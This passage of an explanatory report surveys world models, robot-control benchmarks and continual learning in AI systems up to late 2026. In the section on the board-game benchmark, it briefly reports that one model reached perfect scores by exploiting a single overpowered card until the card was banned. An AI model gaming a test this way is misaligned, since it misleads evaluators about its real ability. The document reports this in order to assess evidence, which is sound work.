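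If each push has a 30% chance of making the cup fall, the chance that it falls at most twice in ten pushes is 38%, so a capable robot presses green when r is 2. The chance that it falls at most three times is 65%, so the robot presses red when r is 3. The researcher can infer from this switch that the cup falls about three times in ten. A less capable robot might switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete predictor of the robot's world.

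The robot doesn't have to store the number 0.3 anywhere or imagine the cup falling before it acts. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. MuZero, which played well even when it barely looked ahead, shows that an agent can have a world model without relying on it much to plan.

The theorem also has an exception, because an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model. To make the cup fall with one push, the agent only needs to know that a hard push is more likely to work than a soft one. Someone watching it choose the hard push would learn almost nothing about the actual probabilities.

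The proof relies on strong assumptions. The world must have a finite number of states, its probabilities must not change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. This last condition excludes worlds with irreversible changes, such as a glass breaking. The agent must also see the entire state and never act at random. It must be competent at every goal the proof uses, and today's models may not be, because their abilities are uneven.

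Richens and colleagues tested this last assumption in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, as long as the agents did well on average over long goals. This is encouraging, but a world with 20 states is far simpler than a real environment such as a kitchen.

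*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions, extending the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and agents that see only part of the state, provided they achieve at least half of the best possible success rate. The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds because the goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might succeed without knowing the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent had to hurry.

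The theorem supports Hassabis's claim that an AGI needs a world model without making the claim true by definition, because it defines competence separately from the model. But it does not support his suspicion that LLMs lack one. If an LLM agent can reliably complete long and varied programming tasks, it must already contain a good model of how programs respond to changes, even though nobody designed one. The theorem can't show whether a given LLM is that competent, so someone has to measure how well it does over long tasks.

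The result also applies only to the environment in which the agent is competent, so success at programming doesn't show that an agent has a model of physical objects. The theorem does imply that a robot can't become generally capable at physical tasks without learning how objects respond to its actions. It leaves open whether the robot learns this from a separate simulator, as in MuZero, or as a by-product of training one large network to act. Richens and colleagues see their result as a reason to build explicit world models, since capable agents must learn one anyway. Someone who favours scaling could reply that if capable agents always acquire a world model, developers only need to train for capability.

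### Language models as simulators in 2026

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts that transformers can learn the state of a game or the coordinates of places, but calls them "often reactive rather than truly predictive". It cites failures to track a changing state and to reason through several causal steps. Those failures come from studies published in 2023 and 2024, so the paper's conclusion may be out of date for frontier models.

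Ordinary text also makes the Othello method harder to apply. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which studies how models write stories, points out that a model may contain information about a later event only because it helps with the current word. If a character has just loaded a gun, a probe might predict a shooting from the word "gun" alone, which would not show that the model had planned one. The paper therefore distinguishes tests that read out a future event from tests that alter the model's activity to change the story. It also cites experiments in which the effect of altering a planned rhyme depended on the model and on where in the text the researchers intervened. Language models may not represent events in prose as clearly as Othello-GPT represents its board.

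Other researchers use the LLM directly as a predictor. For example, before an agent clicks a button on a website, an LLM can predict the page that each possible click would lead to, and the agent can compare them. This is planning with a world model whose state is a web page instead of a table. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several such systems, including WebDreamer and WebWorld. It concludes that next-token training on general text may give LLMs some ability to predict the consequences of actions, and that further training on records of actions and their results can improve that ability.

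The extra training seems to matter a good deal. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), on LLMs that simulate the environments in which agents work, reviews the earlier tests. In a 2024 test, LLMs without special training were unreliable at simulating text-based games. In a later one, such training made the simulations much more faithful, but the gain depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the agents' possible behaviour the training data covered. The taxi networks likewise failed in places their training routes had not covered.

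*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to AI research. Its world model is an LLM with fixed weights that reads the records of real experiments and predicts how well newly proposed ones would turn out. The researchers run a few of the proposals it rates highest and add the results to the records, which improves its next predictions. This corrects the mistakes an agent is most likely to exploit, because a proposal that the world model overrates will soon be chosen for a real test. Such tests are easy to run when the experiment is a computer program, but harder for a robot, which would have to act on physical objects.

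## World-model systems and tests of physical understanding, 2025 and 2026

Most purpose-built world models follow one of two designs. Google's Genie generates the picture a user would see after each action, while the systems Yann LeCun favours predict a compact description of what will happen, without producing a picture. A simpler option is to let an ordinary multimodal model control a robot and see how well it performs.

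### Generating the next frame

Veo and Genie both generate video, but only Genie takes actions as input:

Veo: p(all frames | description)

Genie: p(next frame | frames so far, action)

A Veo user can ask for a clip of a glass sliding across a table, but can't push the glass. In Genie, the user presses a key, the model generates the next frame, and that frame becomes part of the input for the one after. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) points out that LLMs work the same way with words. According to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, no game engine runs in the background. If the user bumps into a ball, it rolls away because the network predicted frames in which it rolls.

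Internet videos rarely come with a record of which keys were pressed, so the model has to learn about actions indirectly. The first Genie, from 2024, did this with two networks. One compared successive frames and summarized the change between them using one of only eight codes. The other used the earlier frames and the code to predict the next frame. Eight codes are too few to describe a picture, so the first network learned to use them for the most important changes, such as a character jumping or moving left. After training, a user could choose the codes directly. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Genie's developers still describe the goal as learning how a world changes depending on the user's actions, and say they are thinking mainly of robotics and disaster simulation, not games.

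Genie 2 produced small, blurry worlds at 360p, according to PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025). Genie 3 runs at 720p and 24 frames a second, fast enough to respond as the user moves. It keeps the scene stable by taking into account up to a minute of what came before, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*.

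| System | Longest session | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| Veo (2025) | 8 seconds per clip | Nothing once the clip has started |
| Genie 2 (2024) | 10 to 20 seconds | A few movements |
| Genie 3 (2025) | Several minutes in the laboratory, 60 seconds for the public | Movement in real time |
| Genie 4 (2026) | About two minutes | Movement, and typed changes to the scene |

The two figures for Genie 3, several minutes and one minute, come from different versions. DeepMind said that Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for several minutes. Google opened the system to paying subscribers in the United States on 29 January 2026, as *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced, and limited each session to a minute. Google also admitted that the controls could lag, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds*.

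Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) introduced Genie 4 on 27 October, promising sound, more natural human motion and "advanced physics". Subscribers got access three weeks later. *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes the model as an early research model that still makes visible errors in longer sessions.

Genie 4 also relies on an LLM. Gemini interprets the user's instructions and plans what should happen, while Genie generates the scene (杨, 2026, *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容*). Hassabis had predicted in January that LLMs and world models would converge. But here the LLM helps keep the world model consistent, whereas his argument depends on a world model giving an LLM physical knowledge that it lacks.

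### Predicting without pictures

LeCun calls his alternative a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder, E, turns video frames into a list of numbers, and a predictor, P, works on those numbers instead of on the picture:

s = E(present frames)

ŝ = P(s, action)

error = distance between ŝ and E(next frames)

When a robot pushes a glass, the predictor predicts the list that the encoder will produce for the frames after the push. Training never compares pixels, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details and keep the position of the glass. MuZero's hidden state could also leave out details, but MuZero needed a score to learn from. A JEPA can learn from video alone and needs a record of actions only to predict their effects.

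If the encoder produced the same list for every frame, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Meta's version, V-JEPA, guards against it by taking the target list from a second copy of the encoder. The copy's weights are a slowly changing running average of the first encoder's weights, and training doesn't adjust them to make the prediction easier.

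LeCun and his colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. They trained its encoder, which turns images into lists of numbers, on more than a million hours of video, and then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. To direct the arm, they gave the system a picture of the goal, such as a cup on the left side of a table. The system generated several hundred random movements, predicted the list of numbers for the image each would lead to, and kept the movements whose lists were closest to the list for the goal picture. It then repeated the process several times with variations on those movements. After the arm made the best movement, the camera took a new picture and the planning began again.

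A robot arm using V-JEPA 2 to plan its movements put a cup in the right place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. The team also tested planning with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, after adapting it to the same robot data. Planning each movement took about four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2. With Cosmos, the arm never completed the task of picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere.

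This direct comparison of the two designs favours LeCun's, although his own team ran it and both models are now old. The speed difference is the more robust finding, because a planner that generates full pictures for every option has much more to compute. But for tasks with several steps, the researchers gave the arm pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, so a person had already done the long-term planning that Hassabis says AI can't yet do. LeCun founded AMI Labs to develop this approach further.

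### Whether the practice carries over to reality

A robot can practise inside a learned world model without breaking anything, but this helps only if what it learns also works in the real world. The best-known early success is DayDreamer, a 2022 project from the University of California, Berkeley, in which a four-legged robot learned from scratch to stand up and walk in about an hour. The robot trained a world model on its own experience, without a hand-written simulator, and practised mostly inside the model's predictions.

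Google has also adapted Veo to predict the results of actions. In December 2025 the Gemini Robotics team trained a version of it on robot movements and used it to compare several versions of a robot controller. The simulated tests ranked the versions in roughly the same order as more than 1,600 trials on real robots. This is useful for choosing between controllers, but it requires less accuracy than predicting where a particular glass will stop. A simulator that makes tasks too hard by the same amount for every controller will still rank the controllers correctly.

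Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, based a driving simulator on Genie 3 in February 2026, according to *Genie (AI model)*. The simulator generates matching camera and laser-scanner data for situations the company's cars seldom meet. This is a sensible use, since collecting real data on events such as tornadoes would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the cars drive better as a result.

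An LLM can also write a simulator itself. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon, Google's general-purpose model, taught a robot dog with an arm to throw away soda cans in a pedal bin. Argon first built a copy of the bin, with moving parts, in the physics program MuJoCo, so the robot could practise pressing the pedal before trying the real one. Programmers have written the equations of mechanics into MuJoCo, so it doesn't have to learn mechanics from video.

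This weakens the contrast between games, which have exact rules, and physical settings such as a kitchen. An LLM that can write a small simulator for one bin when it needs one may not need a model of every kitchen. The approach should work best for rigid objects with hinges, since a wet towel is much harder to describe in equations than a lid. The simulation is also only as accurate as the weight and friction values it uses. The simulator still counts as an added world model, though it is a tool rather than a new kind of neural network.

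### Why a convincing picture can be wrong

Google calls Genie 4 a "key stepping stone" to AGI. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objects that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one.

The glass on the table was ten centimetres from the edge. With a coefficient of friction of 0.3, a push at half a metre per second left it well short of the edge. With a coefficient of 0.12, the same push would send it nearly eleven centimetres, and it would fall. Viewers would find videos of both outcomes plausible because they can't see a coefficient of friction, but a robot needs to know which outcome will happen on the table in front of it.

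Physics-IQ, a test that Saman Motamed, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in January 2025, measures the second kind of accuracy. The researchers filmed 66 simple physical events, such as falling dominoes, from three angles. A video model sees the start of an event and has to generate the next five seconds. The score depends on whether things move in the right place, at the right time and by the right amount. Real events never repeat exactly, so the researchers filmed each one twice and set the full score of 100 at the level of agreement between the two recordings.

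The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only about 10, even though its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. Across the models tested, those that made more realistic videos did not tend to be more accurate about physics.

By April 2025, MAGI-1, from the start-up Sand AI, had scored 56 when given video of the first three seconds of the event, and 30 when given only a single picture. A still picture of a rolling ball doesn't show how fast the ball is moving, which is also why the orbit-predicting network needed at least two positions to apply Newton's law. A low score may therefore be partly due to missing information rather than a poor understanding of physics.

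These scores come from video models several generations old, so they are a poor guide to how well Genie 4 would do. The jump from 29.5 to 56 still fits what a believer in scaling would expect, because MAGI-1 was another large network trained on a great deal of video. But Physics-IQ contains no actions, so a model could do well on it without being able to predict how the effects of a soft push and a hard push would differ, which a world model used for planning has to do.

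### General models in control of robots

In September 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's employees gave the model a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody had built Astra to control robots, but according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, its fifth painting was astonishingly good.

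Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which general models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised ten tasks five times each and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then faced ten new scenes, with a different room, lighting and details.

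The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Thirty of Astra's successes came from three tasks at which it succeeded every time: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt. Every model could walk the robot to a given place. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

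The pattern fits part of Hassabis's argument. An abacus bead can only slide along its rod, so a model that has located the bead has little left to predict. Clothes fold and slip depending on how the hand grips them, and a model would have to predict this or react very quickly. However, failures with laundry could also come from poor hand control or vision. The test measures only whether the laundry is in the machine, so it can't show which of these caused a failure.

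RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks, was another attempt to test such abilities separately. General models beat specialised robot systems at following instructions and understanding space, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. But all four general models lost to a specialised system at handling objects, including opening doors and pouring.

In one failure, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The arms were evidently capable of the lift, and any of these models could explain in writing that people lift a pot by its handles. The model had the knowledge and the skill but didn't connect them. That is closer to Hassabis's complaint about inconsistency than to his complaint about missing physics, although 新智元 concludes that LLMs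 lack physical common sense.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. The researchers described six everyday situations to five Claude models in text, and the models nearly always behaved well. When the same models controlled a simulated robot in those situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke mistakes, so this isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a real home. The results do show that a model's correct answers about a scene described in text are weak evidence that it will understand the scene through a camera.

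General models have still been improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index, which scores each system by its odds of beating an older robot model called π0. The best system's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026, then more than ninefold in three months. Odds can make progress look larger than it is, since a ninefold rise from 11 to 1 raises the win rate from 92% to 99%. On the five benchmarks that Playground has tracked longest, though, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the same three months, after taking a year to rise from 17% to 25%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 now rank above every system designed for robots.

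Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and Playground notes that the robots are slow. But the recent gains came with new versions of general-purpose models, which is evidence against the view that LLMs can't keep improving at physical tasks without a separate world model. It is weaker evidence about how far they can improve, because the tasks they now complete are much easier than running a household.

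### Planning for 27 hours

Hassabis's case for world models rested on long-term planning, an area where LLM agents have made clear progress. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four agents into a newly generated world of the video game and told them to defeat its final enemy, the Ender Dragon. The agents had to gather materials, make tools, find a fortress in one dimension and a buried stronghold in another, and destroy ten crystals that heal the dragon. They divided the work, wrote 2,783 programs to move their characters, and defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

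The agents reached the dragon's dimension after 13.5 hours and spent another 13 hours on the crystals. They also died 605 times, or about once per agent every eleven minutes. With a good predictor, they would have avoided many of these deaths. They could manage without one because Minecraft characters come back to life, but some mistakes in the physical world, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

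The game was also easier for the LLM agents than it would be for a robot. They controlled their characters through an existing software library, and people have written an enormous amount about how to play Minecraft. So the result shows that LLM agents can follow a plan with thousands of steps when they already know roughly how the world works, but not that they can work this out for themselves in an unfamiliar world.

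ARC-AGI-3 tests that ability more directly. It consists of small games on a coloured grid with no instructions, so the player must build a world model from scratch, experimenting to find out what each control does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a person. People learn the games without much trouble, but in June 2026 leading models still scored below 1%.

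That is the strongest result in Hassabis's favour among these tests, but it has nothing to do with physics or a lack of video. It also predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, and robot scores changed a lot in the months after June. The scoring penalises inefficiency heavily, so agents like the Minecraft team, which learn by failing hundreds of times, would score badly even if they eventually won.

### Robots that learn to act directly

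A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. Developers usually start from a multimodal model and train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of them steered by people. Because a VLA doesn't have to generate a forecast before the robot moves, VLAs are a test of whether robots need an explicit simulator.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google's latest vision-language-action model on 10 November. In a trial on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), which adds that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or how long each took. A second model kept track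 of the overall job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

The model's other results varied more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, up from zero for the previous version. It moved a hanging cup to a table in 75% of attempts, up from 29%, and brushed rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from zero. On a production line, a robot that fails once in every 25 attempts still needs someone to watch it. Hassabis made the same point about agents that are good at 95% of a task.

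Other robots have also done surprisingly well by learning from demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he expected spreading peanut butter and putting a key in a lock to require a sense of touch. The company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after people had steered a robot through each task hundreds of times. Hassabis correctly included touch-like knowledge, such as the angle of a joint, among the things that language leaves out, but more video seems to make up for some of the loss.

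These results count against the strong claim that a robot must imagine the consequences of its movements before it makes them, but not against the weaker claim that it must have learned how objects respond, which the theorem about capable agents supports. Hundreds of demonstrations per task is also a lot, and if a robot needs that many for every new household chore, a world model that lets it practise on its own would be very valuable, even if it isn't necessary.

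### Mistakes in seeing

Some failures on physical tasks begin before a model predicts anything. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related questions. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

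The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then measured how often a model answered all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries, and the average for these five fell to 85.8%. If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The actual average is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Clustered mistakes are better for users than random ones, because users can learn to avoid recurring weaknesses.

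Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting a model think for longer helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also finds consistent weaknesses in current models, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people and cover skills from reading text to following a moving object.

Counting mugs involves no prediction, so this result does not show that LLMs need a world model. The models are misjudging the present state of the world, not how an action will change it. A perfect simulator would not help a robot that thinks there are three mugs on the table when there are four, because the simulation would start with the wrong number of mugs. Only 16 of the 544 questions are about common sense and basic physics.

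Failure rates on these questions are also higher than in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They selected the questions in May and June 2026, so the exam concentrates on the weaknesses of that spring's models. The newest models have already overcome most of those weaknesses.

### Whether these systems are still LLMs

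Gemini Robotics 2.5 takes in images and outputs movements. Genie 3 predicts frames one after another, as an LLM predicts words. Whether either is an LLM depends on how broadly one defines "language model". *Robot-Use Agents* applies the term "LLM" to agents like Claude, which grew out of language models but now handle much more than language, and Hassabis seems to use it about as broadly.

If the term "LLM" includes models trained on video and robot movements, a company can give an LLM a better world model by training it on such data, and the result is still an LLM. Hassabis's claim that something is missing could then become false within a year without any new invention. If the term covers only models trained on text, the claim is safer but has little bearing on Gemini, GPT-6.2 Astra or any other leading model.

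The systems differ in what their developers had to change. For a VLA, they mostly changed the data by adding recordings of movements, which supports Hassabis's guess that foundation models will be the key component and also fits the view that scaling is enough. Argon uses a second component when it practises with a simulated bin, but programmers could have given it that component years ago. For V-JEPA 2, LeCun's team changed what the network learns to predict. If general models still fail at laundry and unfamiliar games after much more training on video and action, a change of that kind would be a good candidate for the breakthrough Hassabis has in mind.

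## Continual learning and the attempts at it up to December 2026

The general models that could not load a washing machine had practised each task five times. They could keep notes and programs from those attempts, but their weights did not change. Hassabis thinks AGI needs a deeper kind of learning than this. In Davos he told Kantrowitz that learning was "almost a defining feature" of AGI, because he uses "general" to mean that a system can pick up new knowledge in any field.

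Kantrowitz said that today's models had a "goldfish brain", because they can look things up but the underlying model doesn't change. Hassabis did not dispute this. Google had just released Personal Intelligence, its first attempt at an assistant that adapts to its user, and Hassabis called it "baby steps". Ideally, he wanted experience to change the model itself, rather than only putting a user's data in the context window, but he said that technique "has not been cracked yet".

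His one clue to a solution was AlphaZero's self-play. He wondered whether Google could combine that kind of learning with a large foundation model, though he admitted that games are much easier than the real world. DeepMind also trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so no copy had to learn Go without forgetting chess. AlphaZero therefore shows that a network can keep learning from its own experience, but not that it can learn something new while retaining what it already knew.

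### Why networks forget

When a network trains on an example, the training program calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error on that example, then makes those changes. The calculation doesn't include earlier examples. Because the same weights serve many purposes, a change that helps the network learn a new subject can ruin its performance on an earlier one. This causes catastrophic forgetting, which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989.

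Developers avoid the problem in the main stage of training by mixing all subjects together, but it returns when they train a finished model on something new. *CLaaS* (2026), a proposal for updating models from their use, cites evidence that larger LLMs forget more, so making models bigger may not help.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. The developer can store the old examples or have the model generate substitutes. Replay is dependable, but the developer has to keep paying to train the model on material it already knows.

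Another remedy is to protect the weights that matter most for the old task. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind, Hassabis among them, published the best-known version in 2017 and called it elastic weight consolidation. When the network learns a new task, training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ ½ λ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, and θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task. Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and the developer chooses λ to set how much the old task counts overall. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

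Suppose a network has only one weight. The old task works best when the weight is 2, and the new one when it is 6. Writing k for λF, training minimises

½(θ − 6)² + ½k(θ − 2)²

The minimum is where the slope, (θ − 6) + k(θ − 2), is zero, so θ = (6 + 2k)/(1 + k). With a stiff spring, k = 4, the weight ends up at 2.8. The error on the old task, ½(θ − 2)², is then 0.32, but the error on the new task is 5.12. With a loose spring, k = 0.25, the weight ends up at 5.2 and the two errors are swapped. No value of k makes both errors small. Replay involves the same trade-off, because training on four old examples for every new one gives the same formula with k = 4.

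A second weight can remove the conflict. Suppose the old task still needs the first weight to be 2 but ignores the second, which starts at 0, while the new task needs the two weights to add up to 6. Ordinary training changes both weights equally and stops at 4 and 2, which spoils the old task. With a spring of any strength on the first weight, the best solution is 2 and 4, which suits both tasks perfectly. Protection therefore works well as long as the network has spare weights. But it can do harm by preserving old knowledge that is out of date.

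Developers can also add new weights without changing the old ones. The usual method for LLMs is a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of existing weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000 (2 × 4,096 × 16), less than 1% as many. The adapter still changes the model's output, so the model can behave as if it had forgotten something. Developers also have to decide when to switch each adapter on, or merge them all into one model.

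Methods of this kind already work in narrow applications. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from the German manufacturer Bosch, which added product configurations over time until there were 25. The prediction model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the older ones still in use, and keeping all the old sensor data was impractical. Continual learning reduced measures of maintenance cost by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. But an LLM has to preserve thousands of skills that nobody has listed, rather than do one well-defined job like predicting maintenance needs.

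### Learning without changing the weights

Today's products use substitutes for continual learning. Suppose the conference organiser tells her agent that it booked the hotel for the wrong week. The correction stays in the context window until the conversation ends. The agent can also save a note, which the software adds to its next conversation, or file a record that it can look up when it next books a hotel. Months later, the developer may train a new model on many such mistakes.

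There is a good case that this is enough. Much of what a new employee learns is specific to the firm, such as who approves invoices, and an agent can write that down. People can read, correct and delete its notes, which is very hard to do with weights. Retraining every few months updates the model's general knowledge. And if better models make better use of their notes, ordinary progress will improve learning on the job without a new technique.

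Hassabis objects that storing everything is wasteful. In a June interview that Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, he said that only a small part of what a system takes in is valuable, and that the system has to extract that part and learn it without overwriting what it already knows. He suggested that AI may need something like sleep, when the brain replays the day's events and works them into existing knowledge.

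The limits of the context window lend this some support. An agent that uses 50,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window in twenty working days. It would then have to drop or summarise something before knowing what will matter later. Some skills are also hard to put into words. A robot can save a note that it pushed a glass too hard, but the note doesn't specify how hard to push the next one.

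Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a more general argument. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed believe the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations will always need updating. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but he has a commercial interest in that claim because he and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. Periodic retraining also updates a model's approximations. It is a poor substitute for continual learning mainly when a task requires local knowledge. For example, next year's model for a kitchen robot will have been trained on many kitchens, but probably not on the one where the robot works.

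### Getting better at a board game

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from the research institute Epoch AI, tests whether a model can improve with practice by taking notes. The model repeatedly plays a board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because it is too obscure for models to have memorised and requires very little spatial reasoning.

In July 2026, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games, although Epoch encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. All three stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than the models from a year earlier, but only because they started out better.

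By October GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score in more than half its attempts, but it did so by exploiting a single overpowered card, so the scores were weak evidence of learning. Epoch AI then banned the card. Since then three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, have become the first to improve substantially, in only ten games. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* compares AI with people in its headline.

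Newer models improved in a test that relies on notes, which is the best evidence that the substitutes may be enough. It also weakens the explanation, plausible in July, that frozen weights were to blame for the lack of progress. The evidence is still narrow, because notes on ten games easily fit in a context window and the games' rules never change. Notes from a year in a job might not fit, and the job itself could change.

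Parth Asawa and colleagues designed a benchmark to separate learning from ability. It runs each series of tasks twice, once with the agent keeping what it has gathered and once with it starting fresh on each task. If an agent scores 70% with its history and 60% without, only the ten-point difference counts as learning. In the tests described in An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), leaving the history in the context window worked better than dedicated memory products. So far, such products seem to add little to a good model that can see its full history.

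Agents are also learning faster within a single long job. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 134 tasks that took human experts an average of 57 hours each. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours and gets feedback along the way. ByteDance Seed, the company's research group, estimates that the speed at which agents learn from this feedback has doubled about every three months. But the tasks are designed to measure improvement during a run, so an agent could do very well on them without retaining what it learned for the next job.

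### Writing twenty facts into a model

If notes are not enough, developers have to change the weights, which is still difficult even for single facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small Qwen3 models twenty invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. They trained an adapter for each fact and merged it into the model before starting the next.

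They then asked new questions that required using the facts as well as repeating them. One question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The right answer is no, because Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. A model that states only this fact has retained it but not used it, and the strict scoring counts its answer as wrong.

The results depended heavily on the training examples. When the researchers trained the model on the same statement of each fact in two fixed formats, it correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts at the end of training. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46%.

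In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the two stages independently. Surprisingly, the result depended on the later facts.

| How they taught the original fact | Correct after ten repetitive later facts | Correct after ten varied later facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the original fact carefully did not protect it from later repetitive training, which damaged the model's ability to use the fact either way. But when a model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about a fact, the statement itself typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given it. This suggests that some forgetting is a failure to retrieve knowledge that the weights still contain, which may be easier to repair than a real loss.

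O'Neill and colleagues also tried to reduce interference between updates by forcing each new adapter to work in a different direction from the earlier ones. The updates did overlap less, but accuracy on the questions that required using the facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%, too little to show that the method helps. The simple kind of interference in the two-weight example is evidently not the whole problem.

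Better training data achieved more here than a cleverer method, which should encourage people who expect gradual progress. But even the best result was below 50% after twenty facts, fewer than a new employee encounters on the first morning. For a short list of facts, putting them in the prompt is still the better choice. The original model answered 91% of questions correctly when its prompt included the relevant fact, though under more lenient scoring.

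### Where notes fail

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly compares giving a model written notes with training it. The researchers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, applied eight methods to the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions or kept a playbook of advice, and others changed its weights.

They began with three unrelated subjects, one after another: using software tools, answering financial questions and biology. A method called GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the instructions and keeps the best version, raised the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain was gone after the biology stage. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore affect notes too, if an agent keeps rewriting a single set. Keeping a separate file for each subject might have prevented it. Only one method finished at or above its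 starting level in all three subjects. It changed the weights while pulling the model's answers towards those of its previous version, much like the spring in elastic weight consolidation.

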